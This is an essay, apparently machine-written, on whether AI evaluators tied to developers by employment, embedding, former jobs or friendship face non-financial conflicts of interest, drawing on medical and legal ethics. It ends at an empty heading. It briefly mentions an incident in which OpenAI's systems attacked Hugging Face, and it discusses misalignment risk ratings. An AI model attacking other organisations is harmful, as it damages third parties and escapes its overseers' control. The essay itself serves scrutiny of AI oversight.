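# Conflicts of interest without financial gain when AI developers' own affiliates run the evaluations

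## Who tests AI systems, and what ties testers to the developer

AI evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how much risk it carries. The companies that build the strongest systems, known as developers, run many of these tests themselves, and most of what the public knows about the risks comes from developers, as Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Many outside testers once worked for a developer, have friends there, or work temporarily in its offices. Anyone who tests a system while tied to its developer has a conflict of interest, meaning circumstances that create a risk that another aim or tie will unduly sway their judgement. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list such conflicts among the main difficulties when companies assess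 their own models.

Concerns about testers' conflicts of interest usually focus on money. It is much less clear how to judge a tester who does not profit financially from the result but belongs to the company or feels close to it.

### What hangs on an evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes a two-stage process that its members' internal teams carry out. The teams first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability the company decided in advance to treat as dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the company must add safeguards. The teams then test the safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or release it.

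Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanied the two releases in September, shows how a developer's own evaluations can shape a release. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to make novel weapons. Based on these findings, the company released one version to everybody, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and kept a version with looser safeguards for vetted users. If the evaluators had placed the model above the higher threshold, the company would have had to justify a different set of precautions.

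### Where judgement enters

Parts of an evaluation are automated, with a program giving the model several hundred tasks and counting the successes. But a person has to pick the tasks, and that choice can affect the result. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model looks for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately weak computer system. Success may reflect real ability to attack networks or only skill at puzzles, and the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to check which. Difficulty also matters, because an easy test doesn't show when a model is nearing the threshold, and a very hard one can miss dangerous abilities the model already has.

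According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. When tests saturate, evaluators rely on softer evidence such as staff surveys, interviews and internal trends, which requires more interpretation than a score.

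The developer writes the threshold and can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading lab to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a lab to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically falls short. Both habits may be sensible, but they make the result depend partly on somebody's sense of what is "harmless", when the threshold should decide it.

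Even careful evaluators have a good deal of freedom in how they interpret results. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). An evaluator could reach either end of that range without cheating. Anthropic had made a plainer mistake earlier. For its February 2026 risk report, it surveyed its staff about their use of a model and counted one missing response as negative when summarising the answers. METR (2026) caught this when it reviewed the report, and also objected to the sample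 size, the coarse questions and the framing. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since.

Finally, small differences in wording matter because readers outside the company usually see a phrase and not the data behind it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) treated it as news that the company had moved its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where the difference was smaller. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too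 low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" describe that figure accurately but give readers rather different impressions, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Developers can also influence how outside testers word their findings. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text. Anthropic had a right of veto for another review but redacted nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not affect any of the conclusions.

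### The kinds of affiliate

An affiliate is an evaluator tied to the developer by current or past membership, close working contact or a personal relationship. The clearest example is the in-house safety team. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's report on the misalignment risk of its models, two other staff members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally. The report was therefore checked by its writers' colleagues before any outsider's opinion became public. The 2026 system cards also come from this kind of in-house work.

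Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team with company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. The amount of contact varies a lot. OpenAI's programme of "embedded assessors" began in November. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Evaluators with less contact learn less about the developer, but presumably also form fewer friendships with its staff.

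Former employees of AI developers often go on to evaluate those developers' systems. In its critique of the field's disclosure rules, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR risk report that covered OpenAI. A former employee's ties to the developer are harder to specify than a current employee's. They may include loyalty or a grievance, and they nearly always include habits of judging what counts as a normal result.

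Testers can also have looser ties to developers, through friends, partners and colleagues. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure, credits METR for its candour, and argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to withdraw. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though a METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. People in the industry respond to such criticism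 by pointing out that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judge what models can do. Both points seem right, but neither removes the ties between testers and developers.

The remaining kind of affiliate is an AI model. Developers use models to grade the output of other models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, usually called "LLM-as-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). Sometimes the same company made both the grader and the model being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's own model comments on the company's assessment of its models. A model has no salary or shares, so any bias it has toward its maker's systems must have some other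 cause.

### Money and other ties

A financial interest is money, equity, or a job or contract that the evaluator stands to gain or lose. A fixed salary from the developer doesn't count if no verdict can raise it, lower it or end it. Shares do count, because their value may change with the verdict. Loyalty, friendship, pride in the work and belief in the company's mission are non-financial interests. A single relationship can create both kinds. If a husband owns shares in the developer, they are a financial interest for his wife, and her wish to see his company do well is a non-financial one.

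Several common ties are harder to classify as financial or non-financial. Reputation is non-financial, even if a good name eventually brings in money, and it does not reliably favour the developer, since an evaluator may want to be known as tough. Future access can be either kind of tie. Bak-Coleman treats an evaluator's hope of being invited to the next assessment as leverage for the developer. A researcher with a safe post elsewhere who loses access loses interesting work but not income. For an organisation whose contracts or grants depend on access, it is an indirect source of income and belongs with the financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) covers both possibilities, stating that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

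METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani report that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. They also report that METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The tokens METR uses to test the donor's model simply allow it to do the evaluation, but those it uses for other research save it money. To that extent they are a financial benefit to the organisation, though hardly to the individual who writes the verdict.

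A prospective job with the developer is a financial interest once it is definite enough to involve an application, talks or an offer. The job would bring wages and perhaps shares, even if they come later, and the prospective employer can read the verdict before making an offer. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. When asked whether any evaluator worked for the developer at the same time, METR answered "No", which was accurate because talks are not employment. The bare possibility of working for a developer some day cannot count as a financial interest, because almost nobody with the skills to test these systems would then be free of one. A promotion that depends on favourable verdicts does count, because it amounts to a pay rise.

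### The reference case

An evaluator on the developer's own safety team might have a fixed salary, no shares or options, no bonus or promotion that depends on the result, no prospective employer elsewhere, and a job that is secure whatever the verdict. The evaluator must still judge an ambiguous result against a risk threshold and report it as either "crossed" or "not crossed". The result might resemble Anthropic's figures from the summer of 2026, where the threshold is a twofold acceleration of research, the best estimate is slightly below two, and competent analysts could defend numbers on either side.

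Few real people are in this position. Staff at AI companies often hold shares, and in early November Anthropic was preparing for what Chan and Huamani said could be the biggest stock market flotation ever. Even without figures for individual holdings, the direction of the incentive is clear. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like anybody else but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. The reference case deliberately removes that gain and holds everything else constant. If the salaried evaluator still favors the company, the cause is belonging to it, and taking away people's shares will not solve the problem.

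The question is whether affiliation alone makes this evaluator's verdict less reliable, less trustworthy to others, or both. A verdict is reliable to the extent that it tends to be correct and its errors don't mostly favor one side. It is trustworthy to others to the extent that people who cannot check it have good reason to act on it. Isolating the effect of affiliation requires comparing the evaluator with an equally skilled one who has the same information and no tie to the company, because insiders can have other advantages. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, grants that internal teams have a lot of expertise and deeper access, and credits outsiders with greater independence. An insider could well be more accurate than the outsiders actually available and still less accurate than the same person would be without the tie.

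Even if a salaried evaluator is perfectly even-handed, the public has no way of seeing that, particularly when the evidence stays private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views on hard questions and need not trust the evaluator's judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues hold that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". They have an interest in saying so, because they work with Forum AI, a firm that builds independent evaluations, but their claim is about credibility and could be true even if a company's verdicts were all correct.

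Disagreement between insiders and outsiders does not establish whether internal evaluations are reliable. METR examined the private version of Anthropic's August report and much other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, still reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI on the company's internal measures. This difference could arise if belonging to the company biased how its staff interpreted close results, but it could also arise because the two groups used different methods at different times and the result was almost exactly at the threshold.

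## What a conflict of interest is, and whether it needs money

Whether the salaried evaluator in the reference case has a conflict of interest depends partly on what the term means. *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (Davis and Johnston, 2009) traces its present sense to a 1949 court case, and *Black's Law Dictionary* had no entry for it until 1979. Lawyers, accountants, engineers and doctors have each adapted the term to their own work, and people still disagree about whether a conflict of interest has to involve money. Much of that argument has taken place in medicine, where companies often fund research on their own products.

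### Thompson's definition

Many medical writers use the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines it as a set of circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement of a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as the welfare of patients or the quality of research. Secondary interests include money, but also career advancement, recognition, favours to friends and family, and help for students and colleagues. Most of these are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest.

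Under this definition, a conflict of interest does not have to involve money. Thompson denies that financial gain corrupts people more than other interests do, and explains that rules concentrate on it because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly. A conflict can also exist without anyone's judgement going wrong. People affected by a decision usually cannot find out what motivated it, an inquiry into motives would be intrusive, and decision makers do not always know their own motives. The rules therefore apply to the situation rather than the person's character.

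The reference case easily meets most of the definition. The evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of the system. The evaluator also has secondary interests, which are to see the company do well and to help the colleagues who built the model and presumably want to release it. Thompson's list includes helping colleagues.

The remaining condition is a substantial risk of undue influence, and whether that risk exists is an empirical question. Thompson wants claims about risk to rest on experience of similar cases. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective, which is at least a reason to take the risk seriously. If affiliation had no such effect, the reference case would fail this condition and the evaluator would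 have no conflict of interest.

Thompson also grades conflicts by severity, which depends on how likely the influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The evaluator's loyalty has no monetary price, so its value is hard to judge. But the relationship is continuous and close, and Thompson considers a continuing tie, such as a seat on a company's board, more serious than a single grant or gift. The evaluator also has a lot of discretion because the result is ambiguous. In Thompson's example, a laboratory technician generally has a less severe conflict than the scientist in charge of the study.

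The harm a conflict of interest could do depends on how important the primary interest is, how far the consequences spread, and how well others can check the decision. A wrong verdict on a dangerous model could affect people far outside the company. Review by colleagues reduces the concern only if the reviewers have no conflict themselves, and the internal reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 risk report worked for the same company as its writers. By these criteria, the reference case could be a fairly severe conflict even without money, if loyalty really affects close decisions.

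### Davis's definition

The philosopher Michael Davis holds that somebody has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on another's behalf and have a special interest that tends to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgement. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, he applies this idea to an engineering professor who is invited to join a committee that will judge the professor's own grant proposal. An engineer can fail through incompetence or through a lack of independence. A competent engineer lacks independence when "pressures, loyalties, commitments, or the like" make them less likely to do the job as a competent colleague would. Money could be one of these pressures, but loyalty alone is enough to create a conflict of interest.

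The relationship is the hardest condition to apply to the reference case, because it is not obvious on whose behalf the evaluator is judging. The evaluator works for the developer. If only the developer's managers used the verdict, loyalty to the company would not in itself create a conflict, because the company is the party the evaluator is supposed to serve. Fondness for the team that built the model still could, since it might lead the evaluator to give management bad information.

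But when the company publishes the verdict as a reason for confidence in its model, customers, governments and the public also rely on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator might object that they never agreed to serve the public. Davis's answer for engineers is that their usefulness to "employer, client, and public" depends partly on their being reliable. AI evaluation is a younger occupation and its duties to outsiders are less settled, but a company that asks outsiders to trust an evaluation can hardly deny that they are owed an honest one. Thompson's definition avoids some of this difficulty because it starts from the purpose of the work.

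Discretion is easier to establish, because the evaluator has to interpret a result close to the threshold. Reliability depends on how the verdict compares with the same evaluator's normal judgement. Davis and Johnston observe that a conflict makes professional judgement unreliable just when people need to rely on it. The tie can make the verdict less reliable even if the error doesn't favour the evaluator's own side. The professor on the grants committee may give the home proposal the benefit of the doubt, or may "bend over backward to be fair" and treat competitors too gently. An insider anxious not to look like a company mouthpiece might similarly be too harsh on the model.

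Davis accepts that a conflict is sometimes not worth avoiding, and that the professional may then go ahead if the employer or client gives informed consent and the work will not bring the profession into disrepute. Consent does little to address an in-house AI evaluator's conflict, because the conflict is likely to favour the employer and nobody asks for the public's consent.

### Bias, opinions and divided commitments

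Definitions based on judgement can become very broad. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) builds on Davis's work and defines conflicts by their threat to good judgement "in the broadest terms". But tiredness and a poor grasp of statistics also threaten good judgement, and it would be odd to call them conflicts of interest.

Bias is a distortion of judgement, while a conflict of interest is a situation that creates a risk of bias. Either can exist without the other. An evaluator with a conflict may reach the right verdict, and a badly chosen set of test tasks can make a model look better than it is even if nobody involved had a stake in it. Thompson thinks that once an interest has distorted someone's judgement, the problem is no longer simply a conflict of interest but a different offence, such as negligence or scientific misconduct.

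Having an opinion is also different from having a conflict of interest. Evans, in *Being and Becoming Compromised*, a blog post on bioethicists who take money from drug companies, points out that everybody is partial to their own arguments and that nobody calls this a conflict of interest. A conflict arises when a secondary interest threatens to become a person's real motive in place of the reasons they give in public. An evaluator who has concluded from the evidence that today's models are fairly safe has an opinion. If the same evaluator would find it painful to tell friends on the product team that their model is dangerous, the evaluator also has a motive unrelated to the evidence. Evans does not restrict such motives to money. One example in the post is a writer on development aid who sits on the board of a development charity, which is a conflict even if the writer's intentions are noble.

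Divided commitments are harder to separate from conflicts of interest, because medicine and the law draw the line in different places. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a chapter in an influential report on medical research, distinguishes three situations. A conflict of interest sets a primary interest against a secondary one. In a conflict of obligation, two duties each have a claim to priority, as when a doctor must keep a patient's infection confidential and also protect the person the patient may infect. A conflict of commitment mostly concerns time and effort, as when outside work leaves too little of either for the main job. An AI evaluator who has promised confidentiality and then finds a danger outsiders ought to know about has a conflict of obligation. The reference case is different, since no developer would openly argue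 that loyalty to colleagues should take priority over an accurate result.

The legal definition is broader. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), reviews legal usage and finds that a conflict of interest can arise from incentives or from divided loyalties. A public servant whose duties affect a friend's welfare has divided loyalties, and so does a doctor who enrols a patient in the doctor's own clinical trial, even if neither gains any money. Rodwin, a law professor, wants to keep the traditional definition and is one of the firmest opponents of extending it to intellectual commitments, but even this definition covers some ties that involve no money.

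### The case against a wider definition

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against the plaintiff in a smoking case, *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Limited*. The tobacco company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the plaintiff's experts were unpaid. The judge considered the unpaid experts more biased because they had dedicated their careers to their research. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with this case, which shows that if a lifelong commitment to a subject counts as the same kind of interest as a fee, a company can use it to discredit its critics.

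Bero and Grundy argue that all researchers have beliefs, training, ambitions and past experiences that affect their work. If each of these is a conflict of interest, everybody has one, and conflicts seem so common that people can only disclose them, not prevent them. Researchers also cannot get rid of such interests the way they can sell shares in a company.

They therefore propose several tests. Other people must rely on the person's decision, and one of the competing interests must have an ethical claim to priority. It must be possible, at least in theory, to eliminate the conflict without recusal, which means having the person stand aside from the decision. The bias must run in a consistent direction. Finally, the influence may extend beyond the individual, as when a sponsor's money distorts a whole body of research. Shares and sponsorship pass these tests easily. A desire for scientific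 fame fails the test of direction, because a scientist can become famous on either side of a question.

The most worrying evidence Bero and Grundy cite is an analysis of experts who had to stand aside from advisory committees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each recusal led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had been excluded for supporting a drug or device, so a broad rule that looked neutral had in practice removed the critics. Bero and Grundy add that concern about personal beliefs diverts attention from financial conflicts, where the evidence of harm is much stronger.

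*Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (Grundy, Mayes and colleagues, 2020) investigated what people mean by a "non-financial conflict of interest", using 99 articles, 20 policies and interviews with 16 people, including journal editors and writers of medical guidelines. People applied the label to religious belief, diet, medical specialty and even grief for a pet rabbit, which the editor of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had disclosed in an editorial about animal research. One editor had heard a complaint that a reviewer's conflict of interest was "that we don't get on". Grundy and colleagues conclude that people use the term as shorthand for other problems, such as a committee with too narrow a membership or a clique that votes as a bloc. A fairer committee would address those problems better than a longer disclosure form. They also worry that disclosure forms single out people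 with unusual diets or beliefs, while people whose habits seem normal pass as objective.

### The case for a wider definition

*Making Sense of Non-Financial Competing Interests* (*PLoS Medicine* editors, 2008) gives an example based on a real case. A journal editor receives a paper from her former supervisor. She left his laboratory a couple of years ago, but he has supported her career and she still meets her old colleagues at the pub. She chooses sympathetic reviewers and fights for the paper at the editorial meeting. No money has changed hands, but few scientists with competing papers would think she had treated them fairly. A developer's former employee who evaluates its new model is in much the same position.

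The editors wanted journals to ask about friendships, family ties, mentoring and rivalries, and to have reviewers declare whether they had worked at the same institution as the authors. They reported that about half the conflict-of-interest cases brought to a recent forum of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, were non-financial. They also cited a study of 228 manuscripts submitted to a dermatology journal, in which the odds of acceptance were twice as high when authors had asked the journal to exclude particular reviewers. This suggests that personal and professional hostility affects reviews, although authors who know whom to exclude may also be more experienced and write better papers.

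In *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?*, Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues (2018) argue that status, deeply held beliefs, the wish to return a favour and the fear of disapproval motivate people at least as strongly as money. Their example is a well-paid doctor who joins a drug company's advisory board for $1,000 or a free flight. The payment seems too small to explain the decision, and the respect that comes with the invitation seems more important. They think institutions can handle such interests with familiar tools. For instance, a member of a committee deciding whether to subsidise a drug can reasonably declare that they have the relevant illness. They do not want automatic exclusion, and they share the concern that the FDA's rules removed people with doubts about safety while letting those with financial conflicts take part.

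In a reply printed alongside their article, Rodwin argues that ordinary scientific debate exposes intellectual commitments because people reveal them in what they publish, whereas financial interests are often hidden. He thinks there may be reasons to deal with other sources of bias, but not as conflicts of interest.

### How the medical literature divides

Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research and publication*, counted the positions that medical articles take on the question. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for articles published before November 6, 2023, and found 621. They removed 27 for reasons such as language or duplication and 388 that did not discuss non-financial conflicts in research or publishing. Two reviewers independently classified the remaining 206, and a third settled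 disagreements. The headline percentages have different denominators:

| Position | Articles | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing non-financial interests are conflicts of interest | 198 | All 206 articles | 96% |
| These conflicts need to be managed | 150 | The 198 that accept them as conflicts | 76% |
| Disclosure is necessary but insufficient | 83 | The 150 that call for management | 55% |
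| Disclosure is sufficient, or the main remedy | 41 | The 150 that call for management | 27% |

Only about 40% of the full set of articles consider disclosure insufficient, and about 20% rely mainly on it. Another 26 articles call for managing conflicts of interest without recommending a method.

These figures describe what authors believe and are weak evidence about whether non-financial interests distort research. Editorials, letters and other commentary made up 45% of the articles, and the 43 quantitative analyses examined journals' policies and whether people followed them. The search also found only articles that PubMed had indexed under "conflict of interest". This made it less likely to include authors who think non-financial interests should go by another name, which Bauer and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the near-unanimity. They compared their results with a 2024 review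 by Wiersma's team, which used more databases and also covered medical practice and education. In that review, 55% of the articles supported some form of intervention and 11% rejected it, compared with 73% and 4% in Bauer's full set. Both reviews found majority support for managing such conflicts, but the lead was smaller in the broader one. The reviews also shared 72 articles, so they are not fully independent evidence.

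### How well the arguments hold up

Everybody has non-financial interests, as the sceptics say, but some are more worrying than others. Almost everyone who can test an AI system has opinions about AI, but far fewer work for the company that made it. A rule based on Thompson's scale of severity can cover a close, continuing tie and ignore a mild preference.

The test of whether a conflict can be eliminated is less convincing. A judge whose son is on trial cannot stop being his parent, so another judge must take the case. Under Bero and Grundy's test this would not be a conflict of interest, which is surely wrong. Whether people can remove a tie affects what should be done about it, but has little to do with whether it threatens their judgement. One proposal in Bauer's review even takes the opposite approach, and would require researchers to disclose an interest only if it was relevant, substantial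 and impossible to change. The sceptics are right, however, that some rules would be pointless in practice, such as forbidding scientists to have had a scientific education.

Bero and Grundy's emphasis on a consistent direction makes sense for a large body of research. If scientists' personal commitments push in different directions, some of the errors will cancel out, whereas sponsorship consistently pushes results toward the sponsor. But a developer deciding whether to release a model may have only one verdict, with no others to offset its errors. *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment* (2016), a law article that draws on psychology, treats unpredictability as part of the problem, because interests interfere with judgement even when people honestly try to set them aside. On that view, an insider has a conflict even if it could make them either too lenient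 or too harsh.

The sceptics' strongest argument is about exclusion. A developer could use a broad rule to keep out an evaluator who had publicly criticised its models, while admitting people who had praised them or had no known views. Experts also tend to have the most contacts and the firmest opinions, so a strict rule would favour people who know less. These are good reasons not to treat published opinions as conflicts of interest, but they are weaker objections to a rule about who works for whom.

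The claim that non-financial conflicts distract from financial ones is harder to assess. Only six of Bauer's 206 articles mentioned that disclosing non-financial conflicts could have this effect. In AI, a focus on financial conflicts might also distract from non-financial ones. A developer could take away its evaluators' shares and then present them as free of conflicts, even though they still worked beside the people who built the model.

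The arguments for a wider definition have weaknesses too. The *PLoS Medicine* editors suggested that private interests might be even more powerful than money, but admitted there was no comparable body of evidence about them. *Understanding "interests"* (2025) reports that evidence of problems caused by non-financial conflicts is growing, but that there is still less research on them than on financial ones. Wiersma and colleagues' example of small payments to advisory boards proves little, since the National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions. Their other main example, the effect of Christian beliefs on the funding of stem cell research, is mostly a dispute about the moral status of embryos, and people can disagree about that without misjudging the scientific evidence. The editor with the paper from her old supervisor is still the best example,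 and it is convincing because she has a particular relationship with one of the parties.

### Where affiliation fits

Bero and Grundy list "institutional affiliation" as a mere interest rather than a conflict of interest, alongside religious beliefs and professional training. In medical research, this would often mean the university where somebody works, which usually has no product at stake. But employment by the company that made the product under test fits their criteria for a conflict of interest fairly well. Other people rely on the evaluator's verdict, and accuracy should clearly take priority. Any bias would probably favor the employer. The influence also extends beyond one person, because everyone on an in-house team has the same tie.

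A developer can also eliminate the conflict by giving the work to somebody outside the company. Bero and Grundy might object that this is just recusal, but they accept that personal relationships can create conflicts of interest, and that institutions can deal with them by reorganising responsibilities or adding oversight, as when spouses in the same laboratory are barred from supervising each other. A developer can make the same sort of change. Grundy and colleagues go further and list employment among the ties wrongly called non-financial, saying it should count as a conflict of interest because it creates a competing obligation. The evaluator's obligation to the employer would remain even if, as in the reference case, no verdict could affect the evaluator's pay.

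Affiliation is also much easier to check than belief. An outsider can verify a contract and its start date without asking what the evaluator thinks about religion, politics or the future of AI. A rule based on employment excludes people because of a position they hold and could leave, not because of who they are or what they have published.

This applies most clearly to current employees. A contract ends on a known date, but loyalty may last longer, and the *PLoS Medicine* editors could not decide whether a former colleague should stay away for one year, two or five. Friendships leave fewer records than employment. It applies least clearly to belief in a developer's mission or agreement with its general view of AI risk. The sceptics' objections hold for these beliefs, because many people who have never worked there share them and changing jobs would not remove them.

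Even a tie that is easy to remove may be worth keeping if the insider knows something nobody else knows. Thompson gives the example of a scientist who discovered and patented a promising treatment. The scientist's help in designing the trial may be the only way to get scientifically valid results. The scientist might then be allowed to advise on the dose but not to run the trial.

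## Partiality and impartiality, in action and in belief

Letting Thompson's scientist advise on a trial but not run it makes sense only if a person can favour one side in some decisions and not in others. People tend to overlook this because they call each other "impartial" or "biased" as if these were fixed traits. Philosophers define impartiality more exactly, and have argued at length about when people may favour their own side. More recently, they have also argued about whether people may do so in their beliefs.

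### Gert's definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which a person A is impartial in respect R toward a group G if and only if A's conduct in that respect is not influenced by which members of G gain or lose by it. Calling someone impartial without specifying R and G is therefore incomplete.

The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may care for her children impartially, while putting all five ahead of other people's children. She may also be impartial between the job candidates, whom she should choose on merit, but merit is irrelevant to how she cares for her children.

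The evaluator in the reference case can likewise be partial in one respect and impartial in another. Suppose the evaluator turned down jobs at two other AI companies because old friends worked at this one. If R is the choice of employer and G is the set of AI developers, the evaluator was partial, and nobody would object. If R is instead the scoring of a model's answers on a test, the evaluator is impartial if they would give the same answers the same scores whichever developer had built the model.

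Besides scoring answers, the evaluator picks tasks, decides whether to rerun a test after an odd result, and chooses between methods that conflict. Someone could score every answer fairly and still stop testing as soon as the results looked good for the company.

Impartiality also depends on which group it covers. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes "closed" impartiality, which considers only the members of a fixed group, from "open" impartiality, which also gives proper attention to outsiders' viewpoints. An in-house evaluator could be completely fair to both a team that wants to release a model and one that wants to delay it, but still give little thought to anyone outside the company.

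Gert's definition is purely formal, so conduct can be impartial and still be bad. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a father who has promised an heirloom to one of his two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it, which is impartial but wrong. An evaluator who decided every close result by coin toss would also satisfy the definition, as would one who underestimated every developer's models equally.

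The philosopher Brad Hooker's account of applying rules fits evaluation better. On his view, someone fails to apply a rule impartially if partiality sometimes guides them in a way that conflicts with the distinctions the rule makes decisive. For a risk threshold, the decisive distinction is what the model can do, regardless of who made it.

### What can justify partiality

In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes being permitted to favour someone from having a duty to do so. A drummer may practise instead of doing something more useful but does nothing wrong by giving up the drums, whereas parents who treat their own child like any other child do seem to do something wrong. Philosophers have offered three main accounts of what justifies partiality, and these accounts differ on whether a company is a suitable object of it.

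Bernard Williams bases partiality on a person's projects. Some of these, which he calls ground projects, are part of who the person is, and someone who had to abandon them might have no reason left to be moral or even to go on living. Making AI safe could well be a ground project for someone who works at a developer, and the company would then be a suitable object of partiality for as long as it served that project. Lange notes that this account explains why partiality is permitted better than why it is required, because people are usually free to drop a project, although defenders of the account reply that shared projects can create duties. The evaluator might therefore be free to devote a career to the developer, and might even owe something to the team. But this doesn't support a lenient verdict, because anyone whose project is safe AI needs to know what the model can do.

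A second account justifies partiality by appeal to relationships. Niko Kolodny argues that personal relationships are valuable for their own sake and that this creates special obligations. Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing a relationship in this way already involves seeing it as a source of reasons to favour the other person. Lange includes colleagues among the people to whom someone may owe such duties. It is less obvious that someone could owe them to a company. Critics say that people who help a friend are thinking about the friend and not about the friendship. The difficulty is greater for a company, because it is unclear what there is to care about apart from the colleagues and the work.

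Simon Keller argues that reasons for partiality come from the individuals themselves. If a friend is in pain, the reason to help is her pain, and the friendship is an "enabler", a background condition that explains why her pain gives this particular person a reason to act. Critics reply that this explains partiality away, because it seems to imply that strangers have no claim on us, when the puzzle was why friends should come before strangers who do have one. A company feels no pain, so on Keller's account the evaluator could have reasons to favour colleagues who would lose a year's work if the release fell through, but none to favour the company itself.

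### Loyalty to an employer

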